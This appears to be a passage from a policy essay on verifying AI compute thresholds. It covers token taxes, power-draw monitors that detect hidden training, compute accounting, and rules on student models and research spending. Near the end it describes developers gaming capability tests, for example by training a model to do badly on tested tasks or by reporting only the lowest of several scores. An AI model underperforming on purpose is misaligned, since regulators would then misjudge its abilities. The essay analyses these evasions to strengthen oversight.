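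Chip makers know who bought their chips but not how the buyers use them. At the speeds in the European Commission's examples, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year. That is enough for 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the buyer might instead use the chips all year to answer customers' questions. Sales records would be more useful for finding large undeclared data centres than for checking how much compute a developer used for training.

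Outside auditors can find out what the chips were doing by reading the developer's plans and logs. However, they depend on the developer to show them everything and usually to pay them. They are more like the Danish tax inspectors than like employers, and they would do better if they could compare the developer's records with a cloud provider's.

### A token tax with three stages of checks

Irwin and colleagues build their proposed token tax around cloud providers. The tax would be a percentage of what a company bills for tokens. Companies below some level of revenue would be exempt, and so would sales from one business to another. Exempting sales between businesses is normal for a consumption tax, but it fits poorly with the aim of replacing lost payroll taxes. If a firm replaced its accountants with AI bought from a supplier, the tax apparently wouldn't apply to that purchase. Sellers would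 also have a reason to relabel consumers as businesses.

The cloud provider would run the three checks described earlier: its own token logs, then a standard charge based on typical use, then full access for outside auditors. The first two are still unsolved, even with the statistical token audits, so Irwin and colleagues accept that full access would be necessary today, although developers want to protect their trade secrets.

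The proposal also has a gap for companies that download an open model and run it on their own chips, because they receive no bill for tokens and no cloud provider keeps a log. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, monitoring built into the hardware, and a way to find out which companies use AI labour. A higher token tax would widen the gap by giving more companies a reason to run their own models.

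Irwin and colleagues still prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP, because better engineering can halve the FLOP needed for a piece of work, and so halve a FLOP tax, without changing the token count.

That argument holds for a flat tax per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that is a percentage of the bill. If competition halved the price along with the computation, a 10-cent tax would fall to 5 cents, just as it would with a tax on FLOP. A flat tax would avoid this, but developers could lower it with a new tokenizer or with reasoning that isn't written out as tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different model families and languages. They worry less about tokenizers, because a developer that uses fewer tokens also saves energy. They accept that FLOP may be easier to audit and are open to taxing both.

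### What Norway's norm price can and can't do

The standard charge in the second stage draws on Norway's taxation of oil. An oil company can sell crude to its own refinery abroad at an artificially low price, which moves the profit out of Norway. To prevent this, an official council sets a *norm price* for crude, meant to match what independent buyers and sellers would have agreed on. Companies calculate their taxable income from that price, whatever they actually charged.

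Norway's method replaces only the doubtful price of oil, because meters reliably record how much a field produces. When tokens are sold, the price is usually on the invoice, but the quantity is in doubt. The council can also compare prices in a busy market for similar kinds of crude, whereas there is no market that could show how many hidden tokens a model needed for a question. Irwin and colleagues suggest that researchers work with AI companies such as Anthropic and Perplexity to keep the averages up to date, so companies in the taxed industry would supply the data on which the tax is based.

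The norm price also applies to both honest and dishonest companies, so no company gains by failing an audit. The token norm, by contrast, would apply only after a failed check, so heavy users can gain by failing it. Charging every company the norm for each request would remove that incentive, but companies would then fit more work into each request.

The Norwegian method would suit AI that a company uses internally, which has no market price. The Casar bill, for instance, requires a market value for tokens that nobody sells. An official list of prices for models of different abilities could provide that value, although companies would then argue that their internal models belonged in a cheaper category.

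### Detecting training from a chip's power use

If neither the developer nor a cloud provider can be trusted to report what chips are doing, an inspector could measure the chips' power use. Training repeatedly updates a model's parameters, which leaves a pattern in power use that answering questions does not.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) looked for this pattern using the sensors built into Nvidia chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. Both studies used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used an outside probe, but its program learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else.

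| Study | Tested on | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine kinds of chip, up to eight at a time | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip, 17 language models | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | One H200 chip, one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% detected for five disguises |

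The built-in sensors need no extra equipment, but software on the machine reads them, and whoever controls that software could fake the readings. A cloud provider can therefore use them to check its customers, who don't control the underlying machine. A regulator can't rely on them to check a company that owns its chips, unless the hardware itself prevents tampering. An outside probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

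Even an imperfect monitor makes hidden training slower. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%. With a 69% cut, a three-month run would take almost ten months.

Kimpson's method requires a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, but the inspector doesn't have to guess how a developer might disguise training. When the recording left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant false alarms, which an inspector would notice. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training.

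High accuracy in one set of tests may not carry over to another. Kimpson applied two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp to recordings from the same type of chip. One detector classified all the model's prompt processing as training, and the other missed one of the disguised runs entirely. None of the three studies tested a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips at once.

### Measuring how much computation took place

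Enforcing a threshold also requires knowing how much training took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a method called *compute accounting*, in which an inspector estimates the total computation at a site from outside measurements, then checks that the declared uses explain nearly all of it.

Declared uses have to account for very nearly all of a site's computing. If they explained 99% of a year's work by 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1% would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold. Classification errors can also be large in absolute terms. In its basic tests, Rahman and Tajdari's program labelled about 3% of other work as training. At a site of the same size that did only inference, that error rate would mislabel about 5 × 10^25 FLOP as training in a year. Inspectors could probably rule out much of it, because a real training run keeps many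 chips busy together for weeks, while errors should be more scattered.

Chips repeat some calculations to save memory, which also makes the comparison less precise. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to limit how many operations the hardware may perform for each one the model needs. Re-running some of the declared work would also help, and Kimpson cites related research in which this sharply reduced how much computation could be hidden.

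*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more direct way to count computation. Each chip would have a secure processor that attached a "receipt" to its results, recording how much computation had gone into them. The next chip would add its own computation to the receipt and pass it on, so the finished model would come with a total. This would make the count much harder to fake, but only on chips with the new hardware.

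### Rules that cover more than one training run

Better records can expose a false total, but lawmakers would have to change the rule to cover a model whose accurate total leaves out what made it capable. Suppose four models are as capable as those above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but each developer's own count is below it. The table shows which of these models each of three possible changes would cover.

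| Model | Add up related runs and companies | Cover students of large teachers | Cover companies with high research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies in one group each did 7 × 10^25 of the training | Yes | No | Yes |
| A large company's student took 2 × 10^25; its unreleased teacher took 3 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A large company trained efficiently with 6 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
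| A small company trained a student with 10^25 on text from a rival's model | No | Only if the rival's total is known | No |

The simplest repair to the American laws would be to add up related runs, counting all the training behind a set of parameters, whoever did it. The burden would fall mainly on companies that adapt other people's models, because they would need each model's full training history. If a small amount of fine-tuning made a company responsible for the total, many would stop fine-tuning. Faivre and Cen make a similar point about taxing any form of training, which could push companies towards off-the-shelf models and discourage useful improvements. A minimum like the EU's one-third rule protects these companies, but it also creates another threshold they can stay below.

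A rule that added up work only within a corporate group would encourage separate companies to cooperate by contract, and it would be hard to enforce across several clouds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that many apparently unrelated cloud customers could be one organisation. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting a training run split between cloud providers depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips.

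Pistillo and Villalobos proposed covering every student of a teacher above the threshold, which avoids arguments about how much of the teacher's compute to assign to each student. The rule would impose frontier duties on models small enough to run on a phone unless it included a minimum cost, like the one in New York's abandoned clause. But a minimum cost would exclude students trained cheaply, and training on worked solutions is very cheap.

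Developers could then game the count by obscuring where their training text came from, for example by passing it through another model or company. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this FLOP "laundering" and proposes that chips record how much outside data they receive, along with a digital fingerprint of it. The record would show that the developer had used a particular text, but not how much computation had produced it.

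### Rules that cover whole companies

A company's revenue is much easier to check than its FLOP count, because accountants already audit it. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A revenue threshold would cover supermarket chains and miss a new company that has billions of dollars from investors but no product.

Research spending is a better guide than training compute because it includes the experiments that can make a later training run look small, which no compute threshold counts. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company could use all of it without any single run passing 10^26 FLOP. However, a rule based on research spending would cover a company's harmless models along with its dangerous ones, unless the duties apply mainly to how the company manages risk overall.

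Companies could respond by recording research as product development or ordinary operations, or by moving it to a partner. But many countries give tax relief for research spending, which gives companies a reason to record it as research. A regulator could require them to report the same figure they use to claim the relief, much as a token tax could use the figure on the customer's invoice. This wouldn't help with companies that don't claim the relief or that do their research in another country.

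The American state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer can escape those duties by staying below either one. If exceeding one threshold were enough, a developer would have to stay below both, but the law would also cover large companies that train only modest models. A law could avoid covering most of those companies by using a high threshold for AI research spending instead of revenue, since few companies spend billions on AI research without working near the frontier.

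### Tests of capability and the power to designate

A capability test is closest to what safety rules are meant to track, and a good one would cover all four models in the table. But it can't replace an early count, because the final results arrive after training, too late for precautions during it. Testing every model would also be wasteful, so compute would still be useful as a first filter.

A developer could game the test by giving the model too little time or too few tools, or by training it to do badly on the tested tasks. It could also take the test several times and report only the lowest score. Suppose a model is covered if it answers at least half of 200 questions correctly, and its true success rate is 55%. It has about a 7% chance of falling below half on a single test. With five attempts, each using new questions, the chance that at least one score falls below half rises to about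 30%. A rule that every result must be reported, like the one for American fuel tests, would prevent this. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, and an outside tester would need enough access to the model to look for it.

Finally, if regulators can designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, developers gain less by stopping just short of it. But honest developers also have less certainty, since they can't tell from a number alone whether the rules will apply to them. Decisions may also lead to long disputes, during which the model may remain in use or become obsolete.

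Designation also gives developers a stronger reason to keep the authority from learning what a model can do. They might publish fewer test results, keep a model for internal use, or lobby against a decision. The power to designate is therefore most useful to an authority that can demand information and has staff who can understand it. The Danish letters changed what people declared because the recipients had good reason to expect an audit.
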